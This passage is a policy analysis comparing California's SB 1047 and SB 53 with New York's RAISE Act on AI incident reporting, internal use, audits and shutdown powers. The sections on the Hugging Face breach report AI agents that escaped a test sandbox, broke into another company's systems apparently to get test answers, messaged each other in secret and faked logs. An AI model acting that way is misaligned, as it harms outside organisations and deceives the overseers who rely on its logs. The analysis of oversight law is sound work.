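The RAISE Act may omit whistleblower protections because New York already had a broad whistleblower law. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law protects employees, former employees and many independent contractors who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They must usually try to tell the employer before going to a public body. Nothing in the final act confirms that legislators relied on Section 740, but the law makes the omission less serious. An engineer in New York may have better protection than one with the same job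 in California. New York still lacks SB 53's anonymous internal channel and its annual report on employees' warnings.

### A dangerous model used only inside the company

Suppose a large developer finishes testing a new model on 2 January 2027 and finds that the model could break into a bank on its own and steal $2 billion. The company decides not to release it, but its engineers in San Francisco and New York start using it that day to write software.

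SB 1047 would have banned this use if the risk was unreasonable. If the company went ahead, it would have had to send the Attorney General a signed statement of the danger by 1 February. Annual statements after that are less certain, because they depended on "commercial or public use". A company that uses the model to write its products is arguably using it commercially, but it could reply that no customer has access.

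SB 53 does not require a transparency report, because the company has not deployed the model. If the company sends its summaries at the end of each quarter, Cal OES will hear about the danger at the end of March. Under New York's current guidance, DIGIT may not hear until 30 April, 118 days after the tests. The engineers can use the model throughout without approval from either office.

The public would see only the company's general framework, which doesn't have to mention this model. The company can stay silent, but if its chief executive told an interviewer that none of its models could carry out a serious cyberattack, that would probably break the rule against misleading claims about catastrophic risk. A safety researcher at the company could warn California's Attorney General without waiting for the quarterly summary.

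New York has launched a separate programme, run by a research centre at Binghamton University, to test advanced AI systems. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, and that the RAISE Act will not change this for unreleased models. Because Binghamton is a state university, DIGIT could arguably send the centre an internal-use summary under its power to share with other government bodies. The researchers would then know about the danger but still could not test the model without the company's cooperation.

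### Public scrutiny against secrecy

California's constitution requires the legislature to justify any law that limits public access to government records. SB 53's justification is that incident reports, internal-use assessments and employees' warnings may contain information that could "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". This is persuasive for technical details, because a summary might reveal how a model got past the company's monitoring or where a bank's software has an unfixed weakness.

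It is less persuasive as a reason for complete silence. The company in the example could tell the public that an unreleased model it was using had reached its danger threshold for cyberattacks, without explaining how any attack worked. The announcement might encourage thieves to try to steal the model's weights, but it would also let customers, investors and outside researchers ask how well the company protected those weights. SB 53's own findings say that public trust would benefit from more information about what frontier models can do.

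Trade secrets are a stronger reason for delaying disclosure than for permanent secrecy. A competitor could benefit from learning that a company had built a model with a new ability. Much of that benefit disappears once the company releases the model, yet neither act sets a date after which the internal-use summaries become public.

Confidentiality may also make companies more candid. A developer that expects journalists to read its summary will probably have lawyers remove anything embarrassing, while in a private report it can admit that a test was inconclusive or a safeguard failed. But a company may be just as cautious with a government that can fine it, especially in New York, where DIGIT can pass the summary to the Attorney General. Candid summaries are also of limited use if officials cannot follow them up, and SB 53 does not specifically empower Cal OES to demand the tests behind them.

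New York left itself more room to change what companies must disclose to the public and what they must report only to the government. DIGIT may consider additional reporting or publication requirements if they would promote safety and transparency. It could use that power to ask for a minimum level of detail in the confidential summaries and to require a short public notice when a company finds that a model it uses internally has reached a danger threshold.

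## What must be reported after an incident, and how fast

SB 1047 and the June 2025 RAISE text would have given developers 72 hours to report an event that pointed to a greater risk of catastrophe, even if it harmed nobody. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act mostly require a report only after someone has died or been injured. The final RAISE Act sets a deadline of 72 hours and SB 53 a deadline of 15 days, but these apply only to events that meet the law's definition of an incident. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, and a California official told legislators that SB 53 did not require a report.

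### What counts as an incident

SB 1047, in AGORA's copy, defined a safety incident as one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in one of four ways:

- the model does something on its own that no user requested
- somebody steals, leaks, misuses or gains unauthorised access to the model's weights, or the weights escape
- technical or administrative controls fail critically
- somebody uses the model without authorisation to cause or materially enable a critical harm

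The June 2025 RAISE text had a similar list, but it also counted any known critical harm and any unauthorised use of the model that met its risk test. In AGORA's copy, the test was whether the event provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk". Suppose a model that employees use for office work unexpectedly tries to break into the payroll system, and the company's monitoring stops it immediately. The attempt shows that the model is more dangerous than the developer believed, which would probably have satisfied the RAISE test. Under SB 1047, the developer could have argued that the model was just as dangerous the day before, so the attempt had revealed a risk without increasing it.

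SB 53 uses the term critical safety incident. The California Legislature's text lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or removal, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it

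The final RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's print, has the same list almost word for word. Only the item on deception covers a near miss. Weight theft and loss of control must be reported only if they cause harm, though one minor injury is enough. A developer would have to report losing control of a model operating a warehouse robot if the robot broke a worker's wrist, but would not have to report the theft of the weights of the world's most dangerous model if the thieves had not yet hurt anyone.

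The item on catastrophic risk is harder to interpret. Suppose a developer knows that its model could carry out a billion-dollar cyberattack on its own, and the model then carries out one that causes $10 million in damage. An official could argue that the risk has materialised on a small scale, but the developer has the stronger case that it has not, because the damage is far below the $1 billion threshold in both acts.

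California's legislators added the injury requirement late in SB 53's passage. In September 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed it among the changes made to answer opponents, saying that it narrowed reporting to incidents that "actually result in harm". The change fits poorly with the bill's own findings, which say that prompt reports should inform the authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks".

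The requirement does make the duty clearer, because officials can usually establish whether somebody was injured, whereas deciding whether an event made a catastrophe more likely takes judgement. The developer makes that judgement first and has an incentive to decide that the risk has not changed. Without the words about increased risk, SB 1047's first item would have covered a vast number of harmless events, because AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) routinely do things that no user specifically requested.

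SB 53's whistleblower chapter has a slightly broader definition, which applies to all foundation models and counts weight theft if it causes property damage or loss. This definition only helps decide which employees the chapter protects and does not require developers to report anything.

### When the clock starts and how long it runs

| | SB 1047 | June 2025 RAISE text | SB 53 | Final RAISE Act |
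|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock starts when the developer | Learns of the incident, or of facts that support a reasonable belief in it | Learns of the incident, or of facts that support a reasonable belief in it | Discovers the incident | Determines that there was an incident, or learns facts that support a reasonable belief in it |
| Ordinary deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline for imminent danger to life | No separate rule | No separate rule | 24 hours | 24 hours |
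| Required contents | Not specified | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description | The same, plus whether it involved internal use | The same, plus whether it involved internal use |
| Can the public report? | No provision | No provision | Yes | Yes |

SB 53 does not say how certain a developer must be before it has "discovered" an incident. If a laboratory's model may have helped an attacker injure someone, and investigators need a month to confirm the connection, the laboratory can argue that the 15-day reporting period begins when they finish. Under the final RAISE Act, the 72-hour period can begin much earlier, once the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred.

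The second trigger, reasonable belief, closes a loophole in the deal as Governor Hochul first described it. Her approval message of December 2025, which Berman and Oberfield quote, mentioned only 72 hours from a "determination" that an incident had occurred. A company could have delayed that deadline by leaving its investigation open. The final act joins the two triggers with "or" and does not say that the earlier one applies, so a developer might claim it can choose between them. A court would probably reject that reading because it would leave the reasonable-belief trigger with almost no purpose.

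Both enacted laws require a developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. This faster deadline leaves a gap because it applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. If a developer learns that terrorists have stolen its model's weights and plan to use them next week, the theft does not qualify because nobody has been injured yet, so neither act's incident rules require the developer to call the police.

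When the 24-hour rule applies, a call to the police may not be enough. Both acts make the ordinary reporting duty "subject to" the faster one, which could mean that the faster disclosure replaces the ordinary report or that it is required in addition to it. A cautious developer would make the faster disclosure and also file the ordinary report, since the police and the state's AI office need different information.

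Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents under SB 53 and the final RAISE Act. The state must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's. Public reports could help when the victim of an attack notices it before the developer does. However, the victim may not know which model was responsible, and the same narrow definition of a critical safety incident applies to public reports.

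### A theft of model weights that injures nobody

Suppose thieves copy the weights of a large developer's newest model in March 2027. The developer's tests have shown that the model can give expert-level help with biological weapons, so the theft clearly makes a catastrophe more likely. The table shows what the developer would have to do if each text were in force.

| Date | Event | SB 1047 and June 2025 RAISE text | SB 53 and final RAISE Act |
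|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Thieves copy the weights | Clock has not started | No report required |
| 3 March, 9 a.m. | An engineer finds strong evidence of the theft | 72-hour clock starts | No report required |
| 6 March, 9 a.m. | The investigation continues | Report due | No report required |
| 10 March | Investigators confirm the theft | Report already made | No report required |

The developer would have had to report the theft to California's Attorney General under SB 1047, and to New York's Attorney General and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services under the June 2025 RAISE text. Under the enacted laws, Cal OES and DIGIT might learn of the theft only from the news. The developer's quarterly summaries might not mention it either, because they concern risks from the company's own use of its models. In California, a safety employee could warn the Attorney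 General if the theft created a specific and substantial danger.

The reporting duties change if the thieves later hurt somebody. Suppose the developer learns at 9 a.m. on 4 June that the thieves used the model in an attack that injured one person. It must report to DIGIT by 9 a.m. on 7 June, 93 days after the deadline in the two older texts, and to Cal OES by 19 June. If it also discovers that another attack is imminent, it must alert an appropriate authority by 9 a.m. on 5 June. The developer could still dispute whether the theft "resulted in" the injury, for example by arguing that the attackers never needed the model.

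If the model had copied its own weights to an outside server, the enacted laws' items on weights and loss of control would still require a report only if an injury resulted. But if it had deceived the company's monitoring systems to do so, the item on deception could require a report even without an injury.

### The breach of Hugging Face

The July breach began with an internal test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI had disabled the filters that usually block hacking so the test would measure the models' full ability. The models escaped from their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and disclosed it on 16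 July without naming OpenAI's models as the source. OpenAI disclosed their role on 21 July.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53 (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Mission Local). A Cal OES spokesperson added that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That describes the statute fairly, but this incident was unusual because the company's own models were the attackers.

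Snow's conclusion is easy to defend for three of the four kinds of incident. Nobody reported a death or an injury, which rules out the incidents involving model weights and loss of control, both of which require one. A cyberattack without meaningful human oversight is one of the events in the definition of catastrophic risk, and this attack was one, but there is no sign that it caused anything near $1 billion in property damage.

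It is less clear whether the item on deception applies. SB 53 excludes behaviour during an evaluation only from this item, and only if the evaluation was "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception against the developer. A death caused by a model during a test would still be reportable. OpenAI's test measured hacking, so the exclusion may not cover it. KQED reports that SB 53 "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, and *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) likewise describes the reporting duty as limited to behaviour outside an evaluation. Both describe a broader exclusion than the one in the statute.

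There is also some evidence of deception. Mission Local, citing an investigation by the AI research nonprofit METR, reports that the agents left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. The hardest remaining condition to meet is that the deception must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that stealing test answers is very far from killing 50 people. An official could answer that hundreds of agents attacked a company without permission and hid some of what they did, which makes a much larger attack easier to foresee.

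So a report was at least arguably due under the item on deception. Snow also spoke before METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published their findings in late August, so his statement does not settle how the law applies to what they found.

Senator Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the breach. The bill's list supports him, because the models acted in ways that nobody had requested and OpenAI's technical controls failed. OpenAI could have argued that the breach revealed an existing risk rather than increased it, but a model with its safety filters off is more dangerous on the open internet than in an isolated test, so the escape probably did increase the risk. The June 2025 RAISE text would have covered the breach more easily, since revealing a greater risk was enough. If a similar breach occurred in 2027, there would be the same doubts about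 whether the final RAISE Act covered it as there are with SB 53, and the Act's shorter deadline would apply only if it did.

A duty to report within 72 hours might not have made the news public sooner. Hugging Face had stopped the attack days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own testing, and OpenAI may have gone public within 72 hours of making that link. But Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have asked whether OpenAI had enough facts well before July to form a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, and had therefore missed the deadline.

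### A German website hijacked in May

In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. OpenAI had not disclosed the incident. Mission Local reports that SB 53 also did not cover this incident or those at Anthropic and Meta, in which AI systems gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

The older texts apply less clearly to the hijacking than to the Hugging Face breach. The agents had acted on their own, but taking over one website does not obviously make a critical harm more likely, so OpenAI might reasonably have decided that SB 1047 required no report. That decision would have been harder to justify under the June 2025 RAISE text, because an unprompted attack on an outsider is evidence of how the agents might behave with a more important target. If OpenAI had recognised this in May and reported the hijacking,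 officials would have had about two months' warning before the Hugging Face breach.

KQED points out that nobody in government knows how often models in development have escaped at companies that chose not to disclose it. No law requires a developer to tell the public about such an escape, although California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". An absence of reports could mean that nothing serious has happened, that companies are ignoring the law, or that serious events fall outside its definitions. Given the incidents of 2026, the last explanation probably accounts for at least part of the absence.

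### Early notice or a fuller report

An early report gives officials time to act. If model weights are stolen, the police may still be able to trace the thieves, and if AI agents escape, the state can warn other companies that the agents may have attacked them too. The main drawback is that early accounts are often wrong or incomplete. A short deadline also takes some time away from the people trying to contain the incident, who know the most about it. It may also lead companies to report doubtful cases, so an office with few AI experts could miss the serious ones.

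The Hugging Face breach shows how much the account of an incident can change. In July, OpenAI described an attack by a combination of models, including its GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. By late August, outside investigators had established that around 1,200 agents had found a shared message board and about 700 had joined the attack. But OpenAI's July account already said that its models had escaped and broken into an outsider's systems, which is what another company would have needed to know first. If SB 53 had applied and its reporting period had started on 21 July, the report would have been due on 5 August, two weeks after the public learned the basic facts and about three weeks before the investigators published the details.

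California's longer deadline is harder to justify because it doesn't produce a fuller report. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act require the same four pieces of information: the date, why the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A company can usually supply these within three days. Both acts let a developer amend its report when it learns more, but neither requires it to, so an honest but badly incomplete initial report could remain the state's only account.

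Leaving the full account to the company doesn't solve the problem either. According to Goyal and colleagues, three outside researchers investigated the breach over six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven agreed questions, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact any information that was not public. Mission Local adds that they agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had responded. OpenAI could set these limits because it had invited the investigators voluntarily.

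A short notice within 72 hours followed by a compulsory full report would serve both purposes, and the EU's Code of Practice already uses staged reports. For California and New York, though, the definition of an incident is the more urgent problem, since neither state's deadline applies to an event outside it.

### Proposals to change the definitions

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), the company wants the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI would define these incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party’s security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout development, so that models cannot get around a developer's internal controls.

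Constantin says OpenAI once opposed the law and is the first major AI laboratory to seek changes to it. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* is more cautious about the company's earlier position. It notes that OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom warned about the cost of fragmented regulation but did not mention SB 53, and describes the new proposal as a change of emphasis.

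Extending the law to models in training would close a gap. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a model that escapes after 6 × 10^25 operations is arguably not a frontier model yet, even if its developer plans to use far more. But this gap was probably not why the July breach fell outside the reporting rule. At least one of the models involved was already a finished product, and the main obstacle was that the rule requires an injury or a catastrophic loss.

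The proposed definition would do more to fix that, because it requires no injury. It would clearly cover the Hugging Face breach. It might not cover the hijacking of the German website, since taking over a site does not necessarily expose confidential information. It would not cover a theft of weights by humans, or a model that escaped its test environment without attacking anyone, as another unreleased OpenAI model did in July when it posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. Officials would learn nothing from a duty to monitor for incidents unless the legislature also required developers to report what they found.

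Restoring the test from the June 2025 RAISE text would cover more of these cases. Developers would have to report thefts, unauthorised behaviour and failed controls that revealed a greater risk of disaster, whether or not anyone had been hurt. They would also have to judge whether an event revealed such a risk, which is difficult and which the injury requirement avoids. Legislators could reduce that problem by making some events reportable without any assessment of risk. These could include every confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights and every unauthorised intrusion by a model into another organisation's systems, since both are nearly as easy to verify as an injury.

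Politicians have so far argued more about the veto of SB 1047 than about new wording. Assemblymember Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, told Mission Local that the veto was a mistake and that governments should plan for an attack before it happens. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna said they did not regret opposing SB 1047, and Khanna argued for federal regulation instead.

Wiener's view may reflect his interests, since he wrote the vetoed bill and was running for Congress. In July he told KQED that SB 53 was still a strong law, though he did not consider the work finished. In September he joined Bores and an Illinois legislator, Daniel Didech, in calling on AI companies to agree to slow the development of more powerful models until safety research catches up. The statement from his office proposes independent verification of that agreement, which would be among companies and would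 not change the reporting rules.

SB 53's annual review covers only the definitions that decide which models and developers are regulated, so California's legislators would have to revisit the definition of a critical safety incident on their own initiative, though Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". In New York, DIGIT could recommend a new definition of an incident in its annual reports.

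## Independent audits and why they were dropped

SB 1047 would have required every developer of a covered model to hire an outside auditor each year, starting in 2026. Earlier drafts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act also had audit clauses, but legislators removed them before passing the bills. The two enacted laws only require a large developer to describe how it uses outside evaluators, and a developer that uses none can say so.

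### Compliance audits and model evaluations

In a compliance audit, the auditor reads records and talks to staff to check whether a company followed the law or its own written plan. A model evaluation measures what a model can do, for example by having experts try to plan an attack with its help. New York's new research centre at Binghamton University and the external evaluators in the EU's Code of Practice are meant to evaluate models.

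A developer can do well on an audit and badly on a safety evaluation, or the reverse. Suppose a developer promises to run five safety tests before each release but runs only four, and the model turns out to be harmless. An auditor would report a breach, while an evaluator would report no danger. If the developer instead ran all five tests and then released a dangerous model that its plan allowed, the auditor would report no breach.

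How much an audit has to consider danger depends on the duty being audited. SB 1047's auditor would have checked the developer's main safety duties, including the duty to take reasonable care, and so would have had to judge whether the developer's tests were good enough for how powerful the model was. An auditor who only checks whether a company followed its own plan doesn't have to make that judgment. The company described earlier, which tested for biological risks with a multiple-choice quiz, would probably have failed an SB 1047 audit, though it would have passed an audit against its own framework.

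### The annual audit in SB 1047

SB 1047 required the auditor to be a third party and to follow best practices for auditors, but it did not define independence. AGORA's copy of the bill left that to California's Government Operations Agency, which had to issue binding audit rules by 1 January 2027 and update them every year. The rules had to protect the "integrity, independence, efficiency, and effectiveness" of audits, be consistent with federal guidance, and be approved by the bill's new Board of Frontier Models.

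The audits were to begin a year before the deadline for those rules. In the first year, a developer might have been able to hire a firm that already earned most of its income from that developer, because the bill itself did not prohibit it.

The auditor could see unredacted material where the audit required it, and had to produce a report with four parts:

- a detailed assessment of what the developer had done to comply
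- any breaches the auditor had found, with recommendations for improvement
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had real authority
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results

The part of the audit on internal controls could have revealed problems that don't appear in a safety plan. For example, a plan may require a senior officer to approve each release, while in practice the chief executive overrules that officer whenever a deadline is close.

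The developer had to publish a redacted copy of the report and send it to the Attorney General, who could ask for the full version. The bill set no deadline for publication and did not require the developer to follow the auditor's recommendations. But any breach the auditor reported was already a violation of the law, so the Attorney General could have used the audit as a starting point for a lawsuit. That would have given the audit practical force, but it might also have made employees more guarded with the auditor.

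The bill also prohibited auditors from knowingly making a material misrepresentation in a report, and it let the Attorney General seek fines from auditors who broke the audit rules intentionally or recklessly. The fines were limited to $100,000 for a repeat violation and $10 million in total for related violations. The limit for a first violation is unclear because the bill tied its lower figure of $50,000 to the section on computing clusters.

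The clause on auditors' fines also appears to cite the wrong paragraph. In AGORA's copy, it cites the developer's duty to publish the report instead of the ban on misrepresentation in the next paragraph. The error would have made little difference, because the clause separately covered intentional and reckless breaches of the other audit provisions, and an auditor who knowingly misrepresents something is at least reckless.

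### How SB 53 gained and lost its audit

The version of SB 53 dated 8 July 2025 had no audit requirement. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed one for its hearing on 16 July, and Senator Wiener agreed to it. From 1 January 2030, each large developer would have had to hire an independent auditor at least once a year to answer two questions:

1. Had the developer substantially complied with its own safety and security protocol during the previous year?
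2. Was any part of the protocol too unclear for the auditor to tell?

The second question would have been useful in the later dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, which was about the meaning of an ambiguous passage in OpenAI's framework. The July draft would have required an auditor to report such a passage, even without deciding whose reading was right. OpenAI would then have had a reason to clarify the wording before a dispute arose.

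The draft required the audit team to include at least one expert in corporate compliance and one in foundation model safety. Its audit rules were otherwise much weaker than SB 1047's. The developer would have kept the full report, and the Attorney General would have received only a "high-level summary". The public would have learned about the audits only through the Attorney General's anonymised annual report. The largest fine for an auditor was $10,000, which is unlikely to deter a firm whose clients each have hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

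The committee based its proposal partly on New York's RAISE Act, which had just passed both houses there. Its analysis said that the act required independent audits, and called this arguably the most significant difference between the two bills. But the analysis linked to the A version of the act, and New York's legislators had removed the audit clause from the bill five weeks before the California hearing, so the version that passed did not require audits. The committee's proposal also had other support, including SB 1047 and the report by the governor's experts.

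California legislators had also removed their audit clause by 5 September. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed this first among the changes made "to address opposition concerns". It also noted that the clause had matched the emphasis the governor's experts placed on independent evaluation.

### When New York removed its audit

When Assemblymember Bores introduced the RAISE Act, his memo listed four things AI laboratories needed to do. The second, according to MultiState, was to have a third party review their safety plans. The first Senate draft, S6953, turned this into an annual audit that closely followed SB 1047. The New York State Senate's printed text has the same four-part report, access to unredacted material and publication of a redacted copy.

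New York's draft left out the parts of SB 1047 that regulated auditors, so it had no state audit rules and no fines for auditors who misled the public. Audits could also have begun sooner than under SB 1047, as little as ninety days after the bill became law. Each audit report was to go to the Attorney General with an updated figure for the developer's spending on training compute, which determined the maximum fine in that draft.

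The independent audit requirement was still in S6953-A on 3 June 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was introduced* also lists independent audits in its entry for the Assembly's A version. The requirement is missing from S6953-B, the RAISE text that followed on 9 June.

A change to a definition elsewhere in the bill confirms that legislators meant to remove the audit. S6953 defined "appropriate redactions" as redactions to "a safety and security protocol or audit report". In the New York State Senate's print of S6953-B, which no longer requires an audit, the same definition mentions only the protocol.

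Hochul signed S6953-B, so the act contained no audit for the 2026 rewrite to remove, contrary to Cooley's summary.

Two passages in S6953-B mention third parties, but neither required a developer to hire one. The first required developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them. The second required a protocol that would "enable the large developer or third party to comply" with the act. The Attorney General could, however, have obtained the protocol with only the redactions that federal law required, so the state could have done some of the checking itself.

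| | SB 1047 | S6953 (New York, March 2025) | SB 53 draft of July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits begin | 2026 | When the act takes effect, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, if later | 2030 |
| Auditor checks | The main safety duties, including reasonable care | The safety and transparency duties, including appropriate safeguards | Whether the developer followed its own protocol, and whether the protocol was clear |
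| State rules for audits | Yes | No | No, but the audit team needed two kinds of expertise |
| Attorney General receives | Redacted report, and the full one on request | Redacted report, and the full one on request | High-level summary |
| Public sees | Redacted report | Redacted report | Anonymised information about all the audits |
| Fines for auditors | Up to $100,000 for repeat violations and $10 million for related ones | None | Up to $10,000 |

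### What developers must say about outside evaluators

SB 53 and the final RAISE Act require large frontier developers to cover the use of outside evaluators in their frontier AI frameworks, as one of ten subjects, and to state in their transparency reports how much those evaluators were involved.

These rules can sound stricter than they are. New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* lists the use of third parties among the practices that developers' plans must describe in detail. A regulator would have a weak argument that a company needs outside assessment in order to describe how it handles it, because the duty to state the "extent" of outside involvement in the transparency report allows the answer "none".

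A promise of outside testing becomes binding when a developer includes it in its framework. If the developer promises that an independent laboratory will test every new model for biological risks before release, releasing a model without that test breaks the law. To avoid this risk, a developer can instead promise to consult outside experts "where appropriate".

The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have told the public much more about outside tests. A developer that hired a third party to assess a model would have had to publish:

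- the results of the assessment
- how much access the third party had before release, and for how long
- whether the third party was independent
- any limits the developer had placed on the assessment, or on what the third party could tell the public or the government

These details affect how much a test is worth. Suppose a developer gives a testing firm two days with a model, forbids it to test for cyberattacks, and requires its approval before the firm publishes anything. Under the July draft, the developer would have had to disclose all three restrictions. Under the enacted laws, it can simply report that an outside firm evaluated the model for biological risks. The word "extent" arguably also covers the length of the test, but it does not cover who controlled the results.

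The July draft also banned contracts that stop a testing firm from warning the Attorney General about a catastrophic risk or a breach of the act. Legislators later removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections, and the committee noted that this left auditors and red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) unprotected. A testing firm that finds a serious danger may therefore have to choose between staying silent and breaking its contract.

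### The reasons for dropping audits

California's legislators left a clearer record of why they dropped audits than New York's did. The California committee attributed the change to opposition in general. The specific objections come from public comments and industry letters, some of which were about compliance work more broadly. For New York, MultiState reports why Bores's office accepted the loss of the RAISE Act's employee protections, but not why it accepted the loss of the audit requirement.

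The objection that auditors were not ready came from people who commented on the March 2025 draft of the report by the governor's experts. They said third-party evaluation was an immature field that lacked standards and a reliable science of measurement, and that evaluators struggled to get access to the models they were supposed to test.

This objection is strong against New York's first draft, which could have required audits within about three months. It is weaker against SB 1047, which would have given auditors sixteen months between the bill's passage and the start of the first audit year, and weakest against the July draft of SB 53, which would have given them until 2030. The lack of a measurement science also matters less for an audit that only compares a company's conduct with its plan, because an auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised without knowing whether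 those tests are the best available.

The objection that evaluators struggle to get access is a reason for an audit mandate. They struggle because companies can refuse, and a mandate gives evaluators a legal right to access.

The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups warned of "substantial compliance costs", though they wrote before the committee added the audit to SB 53. In New York, R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates* argued that consumers might be less safe if developers spent too much time on compliance checklists before release. An audit does take up engineers' time, but for a company just above SB 53's final revenue threshold of $500 million, a $2 million audit would cost 0.4% of a year's revenue.

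The trade groups' confidentiality concern was mainly about publication. They compared publishing a detailed account of a developer's cybersecurity to a bank posting the locations of its security cameras online. An auditor can examine such details in private, so the comparison is more an argument for audits than against them. Thieves might still steal the information from the auditor, whose security may be worse than the developer's. None of the three audit clauses set security standards for auditors, although California's agency could probably have done so under SB 1047.

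### Whether a mandate can create the profession

The committee responded to the shortage of auditors by arguing that the state should help create them. It said that a core function of government is to encourage new markets that serve the public good when economic forces do not support them. A company will not train staff to audit AI developers if no developer has to buy an audit. A fixed date in a statute gives it a reason to start, and four years is long enough to train people and agree on methods.

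A law can require audits more easily than it can make auditors independent. If three firms each audited two developers, a firm that offended one client could lose half of its income from these audits. All three audit clauses let developers choose and pay their own auditors, so each firm would have known about this risk when it wrote its reports. Companies also choose their financial auditors, but those auditors usually have many other clients and must follow detailed independence rules. Of the three proposals, only SB 1047 provided for such rules.

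The report by the governor's experts, as the committee quotes it, distinguishes third-party evaluation from work by "second-party contractors" and values third parties because they have no commercial or contractual ties to the developer. It also says that thousands of people with varied backgrounds are willing to look for risks, far more than a developer could employ. A paid audit differs from what the experts argued for, because the auditor has a contract with the developer and one firm cannot supply that range of people. Their argument therefore supports opening models to many outside researchers at least as well as it supports an annual audit.

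The state could reduce the conflict of interest by assigning auditors itself and charging developers for the audits. New York already plans to charge large developers for its new AI office, so an audit fee would extend that arrangement.

These problems are good reasons to regulate auditors, but they do not justify removing the audit from the July draft. Auditors would have had to answer the easiest of the questions they could face, with more than four years allowed to prepare. The late start was also a weakness, because the first audit would have come more than three years after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

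### What an auditor would need to see

Goyal and colleagues treat access, data and compute as separate things an audit needs. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach lacked full access, because they could ask only the questions and see only the material that OpenAI had agreed to.

SB 1047 would have removed some of these limits. It would have set the audit's scope, so the developer could not have narrowed it to a few agreed questions. The auditor would have seen unredacted material, although the developer could still have redacted the public version of the report. The July draft of SB 53 would have given auditors everything the developer had produced to comply with the act, plus any other materials "reasonably necessary" for the assessment.

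Both texts refer to "materials", which clearly covers documents, test results and logs, but it is less clear whether it covers the model itself. A developer could have handed over all its test records but refused to let the auditor run the model. The auditor would then have had to argue that the audit was impossible without running it. Neither text required the developer to provide computing power or technical staff for new tests.

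Auditors under SB 1047 would have had to judge whether a developer took reasonable care, which might have meant repeating a test or trying a harder one. They therefore had more need of a clear right to use the model than auditors who only check whether a developer ran a promised test, which records can usually show. SB 1047 did require detailed test records, but these would have been of little use to someone without access to the model.

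An annual audit may uncover a problem long after a model's release, even when the auditor has full access. If a developer skips a safety test, releases the model in February and receives the auditor's report in December, customers will have been using the model for ten months before anyone outside the company confirms that the test was skipped. The audit can still deter the developer from skipping later tests. To catch a skipped test before customers use the model, the law would have to require an outside check before release.

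### New audit proposals

MultiState predicted in January 2026 that safety advocates would try to add audits to the California and New York laws. A bill published by the New York State Senate would add them to the final RAISE Act by requiring each large frontier developer to engage a "third party verifier" every year to report on whether the developer has complied with its frontier AI framework. Legislators have also returned to outside checks in Illinois's SB 315 and California's SB 813 and AB 1405. AB 1405 comes from Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, whose committee had added the audit to SB 53.

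Like the July draft of SB 53, the New York proposal checks a company against its own promises, so a developer with a weak framework could still pass. It defines a verifier as any person other than an affiliate of the developer, which rules out a firm the developer controls but allows one that gets nearly all its income from the developer. DIGIT could try to close this gap through rulemaking, though legislators could do so more securely by defining independence in the bill.

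## The power to shut a model down

SB 1047 would have required a developer, before it began training a model, to be able to shut the model down and to write down when it would do so. The bill would not have let any state agency order a shutdown. SB 53 and both versions of the RAISE Act have no shutdown requirements, but attacks by AI agents on other organisations in 2026 revived the idea. Governor Hochul said in September that New York might look into an AI "kill switch", and in November a California report proposed letting the state itself order a shutdown.

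### What a full shutdown would have stopped

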